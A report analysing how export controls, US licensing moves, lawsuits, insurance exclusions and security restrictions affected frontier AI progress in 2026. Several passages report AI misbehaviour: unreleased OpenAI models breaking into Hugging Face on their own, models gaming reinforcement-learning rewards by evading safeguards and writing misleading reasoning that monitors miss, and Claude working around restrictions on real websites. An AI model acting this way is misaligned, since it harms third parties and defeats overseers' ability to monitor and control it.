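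US chip export controls are the only rules in the table that limit compute, and they limit it in China. Since October 2022, sellers have needed a licence to export the most powerful AI chips there. The controls loosened in January 2026, when the Commerce Department began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. The Trump administration also chose not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have controlled chips and model weights worldwide.

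A forecast of Chinese AI progress should count chip controls as slowing it. But the controls may slightly speed up progress on the most capable models, which come from American companies. Memory for AI chips is scarce, so a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China is likely to go to another buyer, who may be an American developer.

China proposed its own AI export controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers technologies for models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need a licence to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to let foreigners use them through a website, an app or a programming interface. Already published technology would be exempt, and open-source releases would get simpler licensing. The draft does not restrict training in China. It could slow foreign developers who learn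 from unpublished Chinese methods, but most of that learning probably happens through channels the draft exempts.

### Washington moves towards licensing

The US federal government began 2026 hostile to AI regulation. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) traces the shift in its position to April, when Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order sets up classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered".

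Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this scheme authorises a mandatory licence. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), some officials had wanted compulsory testing, but David Sacks, an adviser who had by then left the White House, secured the voluntary version and a shorter review.

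A 30-day wait before release barely changes a forecast. If every model came out a month later, the time horizon of public models would be about 20% shorter at any given date, but it would grow just as fast. A developer that let the government test a model while its own staff were still testing it might lose no time.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department went much further, sending Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). A US company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter was secret, came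 without warning and in effect withdrew a technology from the whole world.

The letter also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, so it affected research as well as sales. Two weeks later, the department exempted those employees and let selected partners use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a short list of approved partners. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the department then withdrew all the controls after reviewing the models with Anthropic.

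Outsiders can see no lasting harm to Anthropic's research from the dispute. METR's October assessment, made after it, still found that the company's progress had roughly doubled. But the letter showed that the government could act within days, without Congress. Just Security had argued that courts would stop a compulsory licensing scheme unless it rested on a new law or an existing legal power. The Commerce Department claimed that export law gave it such a power.

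Before the letter, the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and for years it had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators doubted the department already had that power.

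In August, officials completed the voluntary testing framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary only in name. The June letter makes this plausible, since companies now know what the government might do if they decline to cooperate. But outsiders can't tell how long a review takes or what happens to a model that fails it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) adds that they don't know which models the framework covers either.

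Senators were also negotiating compulsory rules in September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their bill would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to appeal in federal court, and make developers legally responsible for designing their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

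### Forces that pull the other way

The same Senate draft would override state AI laws. Trump had already ordered his officials in December 2025 to challenge such laws in court, but by July they had not sued over California's or New York's. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed suspending state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

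Overriding state AI laws could also bring new federal requirements. In exchange for overriding them, the House draft would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, while Illinois requires one a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Obernolte and Trahan returned in July with the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

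Present state laws hardly slow AI development, so removing them would have little immediate effect on its pace. The main effect would be to prevent stricter state laws. A company that expects a single set of mild federal rules until 2029 can also borrow and build with more confidence.

The federal government has tried to speed up construction more directly. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to shorten environmental reviews for large data centers and the power equipment they need, and to offer federal land for them. The order helps with federal permits, but state and local governments issue many of the others, and the opposition described earlier comes from them.

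Rivalry with China is the strongest influence on federal policy. In May, Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version of his June order, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*). In September, when the White House announced an agreement with AI companies and an order on "super intelligence", the vice president said the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

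### Would a serious incident change this?

People who expect strict regulation usually expect a disaster to bring it about, and events in 2026 offer some support for this view. A company's announcement about its own model was enough to make the White House change course, though nobody had died. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of catastrophic harm (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). A month later, a Democratic congressman wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on keeping models contained (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

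Some of the industry might not resist regulation. Amodei wrote in June that the government should have "the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, though with protection against arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein, a law professor, doubts that the Commerce Department's letter was what Amodei had in mind.

The opposing argument is that no government will hold back its own companies while a rival continues. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (June 2026) warned that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. If officials believe this, they will lift any restriction quickly, as the Commerce Department did. An incident involving a Chinese model might even push them to speed up American development.

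But rivalry did not prevent the June letter, which the department justified partly by the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get the models. Fear of China makes officials reluctant to slow American training and eager to control who can use the resulting models. Every fast federal action in 2026 fits this pattern. Officials restricted access to finished models and separately asked developers to limit some sensitive research, but they did not limit the compute for a training run.

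An incident would therefore probably bring quick restrictions on release, since the executive can act in days and Illinois showed that a legislature can pass a prepared bill in weeks. Limits on training are less likely, because the United States would lose its lead unless China accepted them too, and negotiating that would take time. They would become more likely if an incident frightened officials enough that they saw their own developers' next model as a greater danger than losing the lead, but nothing in 2026 tested how officials would act in that case.

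## Lawsuits, damages and insurance

People harmed by an AI product don't need a new law to seek compensation, because the ordinary rules on negligence, defective products and copyright already let them sue. A company that expects to lose such suits has a reason to change its product before any regulator acts. It can treat the risk as a running cost:

expected cost = chance of harm × chance of being held liable × damages

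Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 10 million users and contributes to the serious harm of ten of them each year. If one in five of their families wins or settles a case, for an average of $5 million, the expected cost is 10 × 0.2 × $5 million = $10 million a year, or $1 per user.

An age check that prevents half the harm would save the company $5 million a year, so it is worth adding if it costs less than that. The company could instead raise its price by about 8 cents a month. If teenagers account for 60% of the harm but bring in only $4 million a year, they cost the company $2 million more than that, and it would do better to exclude them. All of these responses slow the product's spread a little. But by the same measure the harm comes to $50 million a year, and the company pays for only a fifth of it, so it will take fewer precautions than the harm justifies.

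### How the signal fails

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster for which a company would certainly owe $1 billion. The expected damages are $10 million a year, but if the company has only $50 million, its own expected cost is $500,000. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A frontier developer has much more to lose. Anthropic's $131 billion in cash would cover a $1 billion disaster many times over, so its expected cost would fall short of the expected damages only for far larger disasters.

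Harm can also be hard to trace or to attribute to the developer. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes how developers' contracts shift liability to their customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the amount that customer paid in the previous 12 months, and its main rivals offer similar terms. These terms protect customers against copyright claims, but not against claims over injuries, discrimination or defamation.

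Sometimes the harmed company has no contract with the AI developer. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of compute to pay for defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote about the incident.

Courts are also slow. The cases below took from about 15 months to more than six years, so a suit over today's model would probably end after much more capable models had replaced it.

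### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with bots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters. In 2024 a Florida mother sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families followed. According to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), the company added pop-ups pointing users to mental health resources and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its bots. The restriction on under-18s came in late 2025, before the company settled five of the cases in early 2026. So the suits changed the product in roughly a year, without a court order.

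Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (CBS News, 2026). But the company told the court that its business was unsustainable even without the legal costs, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026).

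The lawsuits against Character.AI probably hastened a failure that was already likely. According to the chief executive's statement to the court, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company spent $56.1 million on compute and $19.7 million on staff from January to August 2026, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million in a month. At that rate of spending, it would have lost about $4 million even in its best month, before legal costs.

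Families who had not settled may collect little. Character.AI owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and in early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The buyer may inherit some of the obligations, because state attorneys general had told the court that any sale must deal with child safety and privacy (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

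### The copyright cases

Copyright suits affect frontier developers more directly, because they concern how companies train models. The developers' main defence is fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and whether the result competes with the original.

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully taken millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026 (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). It is the largest known settlement of a US copyright case, and the judge rejected objections that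 it was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

The formula shows why Anthropic might settle a case it had partly won. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, or $72 billion for 482,000 books, which is more than eight times Anthropic's annualized revenue in November 2025. A 2% chance of that award has an expected cost of about $1.5 billion, the same as the settlement, and the award could have ruined the company.

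The settlement penalised Anthropic for how it got the books, which is easy for developers to change. At, say, $30 a copy, buying all 482,000 would have cost about $14 million, a hundredth of what Anthropic paid. The settlement therefore gives developers a strong reason to buy the books they train on but almost no reason to train less.

The law on training itself remains unsettled. A second California judge ruled for Meta in June 2025 but warned that such copying would often be illegal, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on about 25,000 memos. Many of the memos were based on the summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters writes for its own search service, Westlaw. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH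 v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) held that this was not fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the summaries for a very similar purpose.

Lawyers disagree about what the ruling means for chatbots. ROSS's tool returned passages from existing court opinions rather than writing new text, a difference the court noted. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, nevertheless thinks the reasoning threatens generative AI companies. He writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got the law wrong. The ruling binds federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, while the main suits against frontier developers are in New York and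 California.

Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020, and ROSS was defunct by the time of the appeal, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*, so the ruling came too late to matter to the company. The appeal settled only two questions, so the case, now more than six years old, may continue.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and the combined cases by news publishers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). Bot Mutiny notes that the US Justice Department has filed a statement supporting OpenAI, arguing that training on copyrighted writing is legal and essential to national security. CSIS reports that the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI,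 and that state attorneys general opened a broad investigation of the company in June 2026.

### Insurers withdraw

A business usually pays an insurer a fixed premium to cover costs like these. Until recently, ordinary business policies covered AI losses by default because they didn't mention AI, so insurers were carrying a risk they had never priced. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that lawyers call this arrangement "silent AI".

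In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Berkley's clause would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer might lose coverage over a weak allegation.

In January 2026 ISO, which drafts the standard wording for most American general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and advertising harms such as defamation. One narrower version removes cover only for the advertising harms, and another only for injuries and damage that a company's products and finished work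 cause.

CSIS reports that by April state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. In July, ISO confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

These counts probably overstate the change. An insurer with approval to use an exclusion may not use it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. In September, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). A month later, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh argued against broad exclusions, saying they would create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create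 Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Insurers have good reasons to hesitate to cover AI. Premiums depend on the size of a typical loss, and AI losses have ranged from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Insurers also can't easily see how a customer uses AI, and the customers with the riskiest uses are the most eager to buy cover. Above all, insurance works by spreading separate losses over many customers, but one fault in a popular model could cause thousands of claims at once. Specialist insurers sell AI policies, but CSIS finds that these pay at most $25–50 million per customer.

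CSIS expects the exclusions to slow AI adoption, because many companies forbid activities they can't insure, and business customers often refuse suppliers without insurance. This is plausible for hospitals or engineering firms, where one mistake can be very expensive. But companies already accept contracts that leave them with most of the liability, and Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in the same spring that regulators were approving the exclusions. The exclusions take effect as policies are renewed, so any slowdown may not be visible until 2027.

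The closest precedent is cyber insurance. Insurers excluded hacking losses from ordinary policies, then built a separate market for them over about 20 years. Companies kept connecting their businesses to the internet during that time.

Frontier developers can't buy enough insurance. Dey (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person put the figure much lower. OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money to insure itself, and Anthropic was partly using its own funds for potential settlements. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that OpenAI had raised $60 billion by then, which is 200 times the highest estimate of its cover.

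### Whom liability slows

The table compares the largest sums with what the same companies spend or lose.

| Sum | Amount | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's settlement over pirated books | $1.5 billion | About 2 weeks of its compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Maximum legal damages for the same books | $72 billion | Nearly 2 years of compute spending at that rate |
| OpenAI's reported insurance for AI risks | Up to $300 million | About 2 days of its planned compute spending for 2026 |
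| Character.AI's assets at bankruptcy | $50–100 million | 6 to 12 months of its losses |

Liability has barely slowed frontier research. A $15 billion bill for OpenAI, ten times what Anthropic paid, would equal 30% of its planned compute spending for 2026. Because that spending has been tripling each year, a one-off cut of that size would set OpenAI back by about four months, or less if investors covered part of the bill. Most claims also require harm to an outsider, and a model used only for its developer's own research rarely causes any, though the Hugging Face break-in shows that it can.

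Lawsuits are also growing more slowly than the budgets that pay for them. US suits involving generative AI rose 137% (about 2.4-fold) between 2024 and 2025, according to data that CSIS cites, while Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year. Unless the average payment rises, legal costs will be a shrinking share of a frontier developer's budget.

Liability has mainly affected what companies release, and to whom. Character.AI, for example, stopped offering minors open-ended chat. Such changes delay or narrow particular products, but they don't make the underlying models less capable.

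Lawsuits hurt smaller companies most, because they can't raise billions to settle a case or wait six years for a ruling. But neither ROSS nor Character.AI was at the frontier when it failed. Character.AI had already stopped developing its own models to save money, and its founders had returned to Google. When liability drives out a small company, its staff and customers may move to a larger one, which would concentrate the industry without slowing the development of the most capable models.

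A final ruling that training itself infringes copyright would affect every American developer at once. The damages could approach the legal maximum, and US law lets a judge order the destruction of infringing copies. If a judge treated a trained model as such a copy, the developer might have to license its data and train again, which would take months of compute as well as money. The Justice Department's support for OpenAI suggests the government would try to prevent this. Appeals would take time, so the risk hardly affects forecasts for 2027 but deserves some weight in forecasts for 2029 and later.

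## Security restrictions and models held back

A developer or a government body such as a spy agency can restrict a model as soon as tests show that it could do harm, whereas a lawsuit needs someone who has already suffered harm. The tests might show that the model can find flaws in software, break codes or help someone build a weapon. The developer or government can then limit who may use the model, what researchers may do with it, or whether the company trains a stronger one. Because these restrictions respond directly to what AI can do, they can take effect before anyone has lost a job or built a data center.

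In cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private, AI developers have withheld more as their models have become more capable. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how its researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a method of signing digital documents designed to withstand quantum computers. The model also found a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use, and Anthropic published both. Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI later found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they would not publish their methods.

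### Slower release and slower development

A developer that holds a model back loses sales, but its researchers can still use the model, as they can while it awaits government approval. They may also get more chips. Suppose Anthropic gives research 55% of its compute and customers 30%, which fits its accounts for the first half of 2026. If holding a model back freed half of the customers' share and researchers got those chips, research would have 70% of the total, an increase of more than a quarter. Half is a generous guess, because customers would keep using older models.

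A ban on one kind of research stops work in that field but may not affect other fields. Delaying a training run slows general capability most directly, because it postpones the next model and whatever the company would have built with it.

METR's November trend covers only public models, so forecasters can mistake slower release for slower development. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers now release models two months after finishing them, and that a year from now they wait six months. Over that year, public models would gain only eight months of progress. Their time horizon would double every 5.4 months, even if that of internal models kept doubling every 3.6 months.

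### From Mythos to Astra

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected security researchers and organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It later gave access to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One (2026). In June, an official said that red teams at the National Security Agency, which attack systems to find their weaknesses, had lost access to Mythos because their permission came through Glasswing.

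The restriction didn't keep the ability rare for long. Defense One (2026) reported that by August, Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers had introduced a growing number of models with similar skills.

GPT-5.6 had a limited launch in June after the US government asked OpenAI to restrict it, the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that complying was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. In September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. It still planned a broad release, and at first limited only the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic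 courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Restricting one skill costs a company much less revenue than holding back the whole model.

None of these limits visibly slowed development, but outsiders don't see all of them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" without saying so publicly.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can copy them, so Moonshot can't limit who uses a model after release. It therefore acted before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, amid growing fears of AI-powered hacking reported in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases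 Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model scored 33%, so the new one kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over it.

Moonshot did not slow the model's general progress. It gave K3.1 Pro substantially more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, across hundreds of kinds of task, as Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. According to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the model led open-weight models on 3 December on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Hacking ability is also rising quickly in models that anyone can download. In tests by NIST, the US standards agency, the older Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. That beat GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June.

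### Keeping the strongest models inside

By November, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to release their strongest models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had far more powerful models than their public ones, and that the unreleased models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

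The sources gave two main reasons. More capable models are better at cheating to earn reinforcement-learning rewards, including by getting around safeguards. The strongest models also show less of their reasoning, and some write a misleading account of it, so people monitoring it can miss a dangerous plan.

Some employees think researchers can fix these problems. Others want to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some want to stop training new ones. The last two proposals would have nearly opposite effects on capability. A company that kept training but stopped releasing its models could shift chips from customers to research, at least until its money ran short, while one that stopped training would have to rely on its existing models.

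Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it may slow down or hold back even when doing so hurts the company. It said it had already delayed a training run to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Altman had also praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Many of the employees were not reassured, and told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

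Recent events support Anthropic's point about internal models. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were unreleased. Internal models can also advance research without being available to the public. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years.

### The cryptography pause

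Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so a faster way to solve one can expose all the data it protects. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA they were making much faster progress than expected on this mathematics. The conversations began in the summer. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could if they used enough compute. The administration asked them to pause.

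VandeHei says it is unclear whether all three companies complied, but two people told Reuters that they had, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of them said Anthropic had been on hold since October and had lost nearly two months. Google's work reportedly stopped in November.

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, and they did not announce a pause.

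The NSA was meanwhile considering stricter rules. Reuters' sources said that people in the AI industry might need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, and that the agency might get to see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether the government meant to make these formal requirements or who would enforce them.

So far, the pause has had little effect on general capability, because training a better language model doesn't involve code-breaking and METR's time horizon depends little on it. The added safeguards could have a wider effect if they also made models refuse related mathematics, but nobody has reported such refusals.

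Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, objects to slowing this research at all. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She accepts that companies should be careful about disclosing discoveries, because operators need time to repair affected systems, but argues that delaying the discoveries themselves is different. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it. A mathematical result can't be assumed to stay inside one country or a few companies, and slowing legitimate research won't stop an adversary from finding it.

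The NSA's best reply is that adversaries could steal the work. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would take American findings and use them to break codes, and a company that pauses has fewer findings to steal. Secrecy may also give organizations more time to switch to newer encryption that does not share these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

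But a pause doesn't slow a rival who makes the discovery independently. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that holds in cryptography, a two-month pause uses up about two-thirds of the lead. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The US government tried and failed to control advanced encryption programs in the 1990s.

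This objection also implies a limit on how long restricting the leaders can delay the date when AI first reaches some ability. If rivals are three months behind and continue at the same pace, stopping the leaders for a year delays that date by about three months. The delay would be longer if the rivals depended on the leaders' published methods or lacked the chips to keep going.

### Anthropic delays a training run

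Anthropic's announcement on 30 November is the clearest case of a security concern slowing development itself. Amodei said the company had delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect its weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees to this work from the teams that make its models more capable.

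Anthropic's delay of its latest frontier model will last at least six weeks. Amodei said he could extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He also introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve future ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). This wait adds time to the reinforcing loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

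Amodei said no particular incident caused Anthropic's delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes his view that a complete halt would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Rivalry therefore limits how long Anthropic is likely to wait voluntarily. Amodei also wants other companies to slow down, and wants laws that could block the training of models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities.

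If all progress at Anthropic stopped for six weeks and then resumed at the November pace, its models' time horizon would be about 23% shorter at any later date than it would have been without the pause. The real loss should be smaller because the delay covers only pre-training, not the company's other research and development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). Researchers can use the idle chips for experiments or further training of existing models.

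An earlier security measure at Anthropic had a narrower effect, slowing the measurement of some abilities more than training. In October 2026, the company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Testers then have to study online behavior on simulated websites, which take work to build and may be less realistic.

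### What it costs to protect the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. One defence is to limit how much data can leave the computers that store the weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier, so at one byte each its weights fill about 2.8 terabytes. If outgoing traffic could not exceed 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need about nine months to copy them. But the same limit would apply to researchers moving large files. Other defences also take up researchers' time. For example, a lab might give fewer people access to the weights or require a second person to approve changes to the code that handles them.

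The table gives rough upper estimates of how much such measures would slow AI progress. The two rows about staff use Tadepalli's formula for software progress, which has an exponent of 0.55 on labour. The assumptions are invented, and the last row describes a rule that nobody has proposed.

| Measure | Assumption | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training starts six weeks late | All progress stops in the meantime | One-off loss of six weeks |
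| 14-day wait with each new model | A new model every four months, and no progress during the wait | Pace about 10% slower |
| 100 staff move to safeguards | They were a tenth of the staff improving capabilities | Software progress about 6% slower |
| Clearances for all frontier research | 40% of researchers can't get one | Software progress about 25% slower |

The six-week delay shifts the trend line once, while the other measures lower its slope for as long as they last. After two years, a 10% slower pace would leave progress more than two months behind, which is longer than the widely reported delay.

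Requiring clearances would burden American AI companies more than any other measure because they employ experts from all over the world. Under the rules that the NSA is considering for cryptography, the companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign staff or leave key research to Americans. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. A company could replace some of the lost labour with AI agents, but it would then depend more on the models that the restrictions are meant to control.

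## Whether leaving reactions out has made forecasts wrong

A forecaster can ignore chip shortages, moratoriums and security rules and still get the date right if those forces are weak or if another omitted force pushes the other way. We can only check a forecast once its date has passed, and few long-range AI forecasts have reached that point. There are older records of forecasts for epidemics and power stations, though. For one epidemic, researchers have measured how much a forecast improves when it includes people's reactions.

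### Forecasting deaths from COVID-19

An epidemic grows exponentially until people react to it. As deaths rise, people stay at home, governments close schools, and infections fall. From April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gathered forecasts of COVID-19 deaths from dozens of research groups. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, compared 490,210 of these forecasts with the deaths that followed. The forecasts came from 61 models, covered the United States and its states and territories, and were made 1 to 20 weeks ahead.

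Some groups forecast deaths by fitting a curve to past deaths, or by training a machine-learning system on them, without representing how a virus spreads. About half modelled the infection itself, dividing the population into people who could catch the virus, people who had it and people who could no longer catch it, and calculating how fast people moved between these categories. Curve fitting was more accurate than most of these infection models up to four or five weeks ahead and less accurate beyond that. Most people who will die in the next few weeks are already infected, so the recent trend is a good guide to those deaths, much as most of next year's compute will come from chip factories that are already running.

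This comparison can't show that the method caused the accuracy, because the better teams may have chosen the better methods. Rahmandad and colleagues therefore built a deliberately simple infection model, which ignores age, travel, hospitals, vaccines and new variants. In it, the virus spreads less easily some time after people have seen more deaths, and more easily again once deaths decline. They ran it for 46 Sundays between May 2020 and March 2021, each time using only data up to the day before, and then repeated the runs with one feature removed at a time.

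The simple model with the reaction included beat the median of all the groups' forecasts, a demanding benchmark because a median ignores outliers. Beyond five weeks, it ranked second among the individual models. Without the reaction, it did much worse than the median and worse than most individual models. The other features mattered less. Adjusting the model to the latest data before each forecast helped for about eight weeks, and allowing for the weather helped mainly at longer range.

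As far as Rahmandad and colleagues could establish, only one other model calculated people's reaction from its own projected deaths. That model, from the health research institute IHME, assumed restrictions would be imposed whenever projected deaths passed 8 per million people a day. Its long-range forecasts were also among the best.

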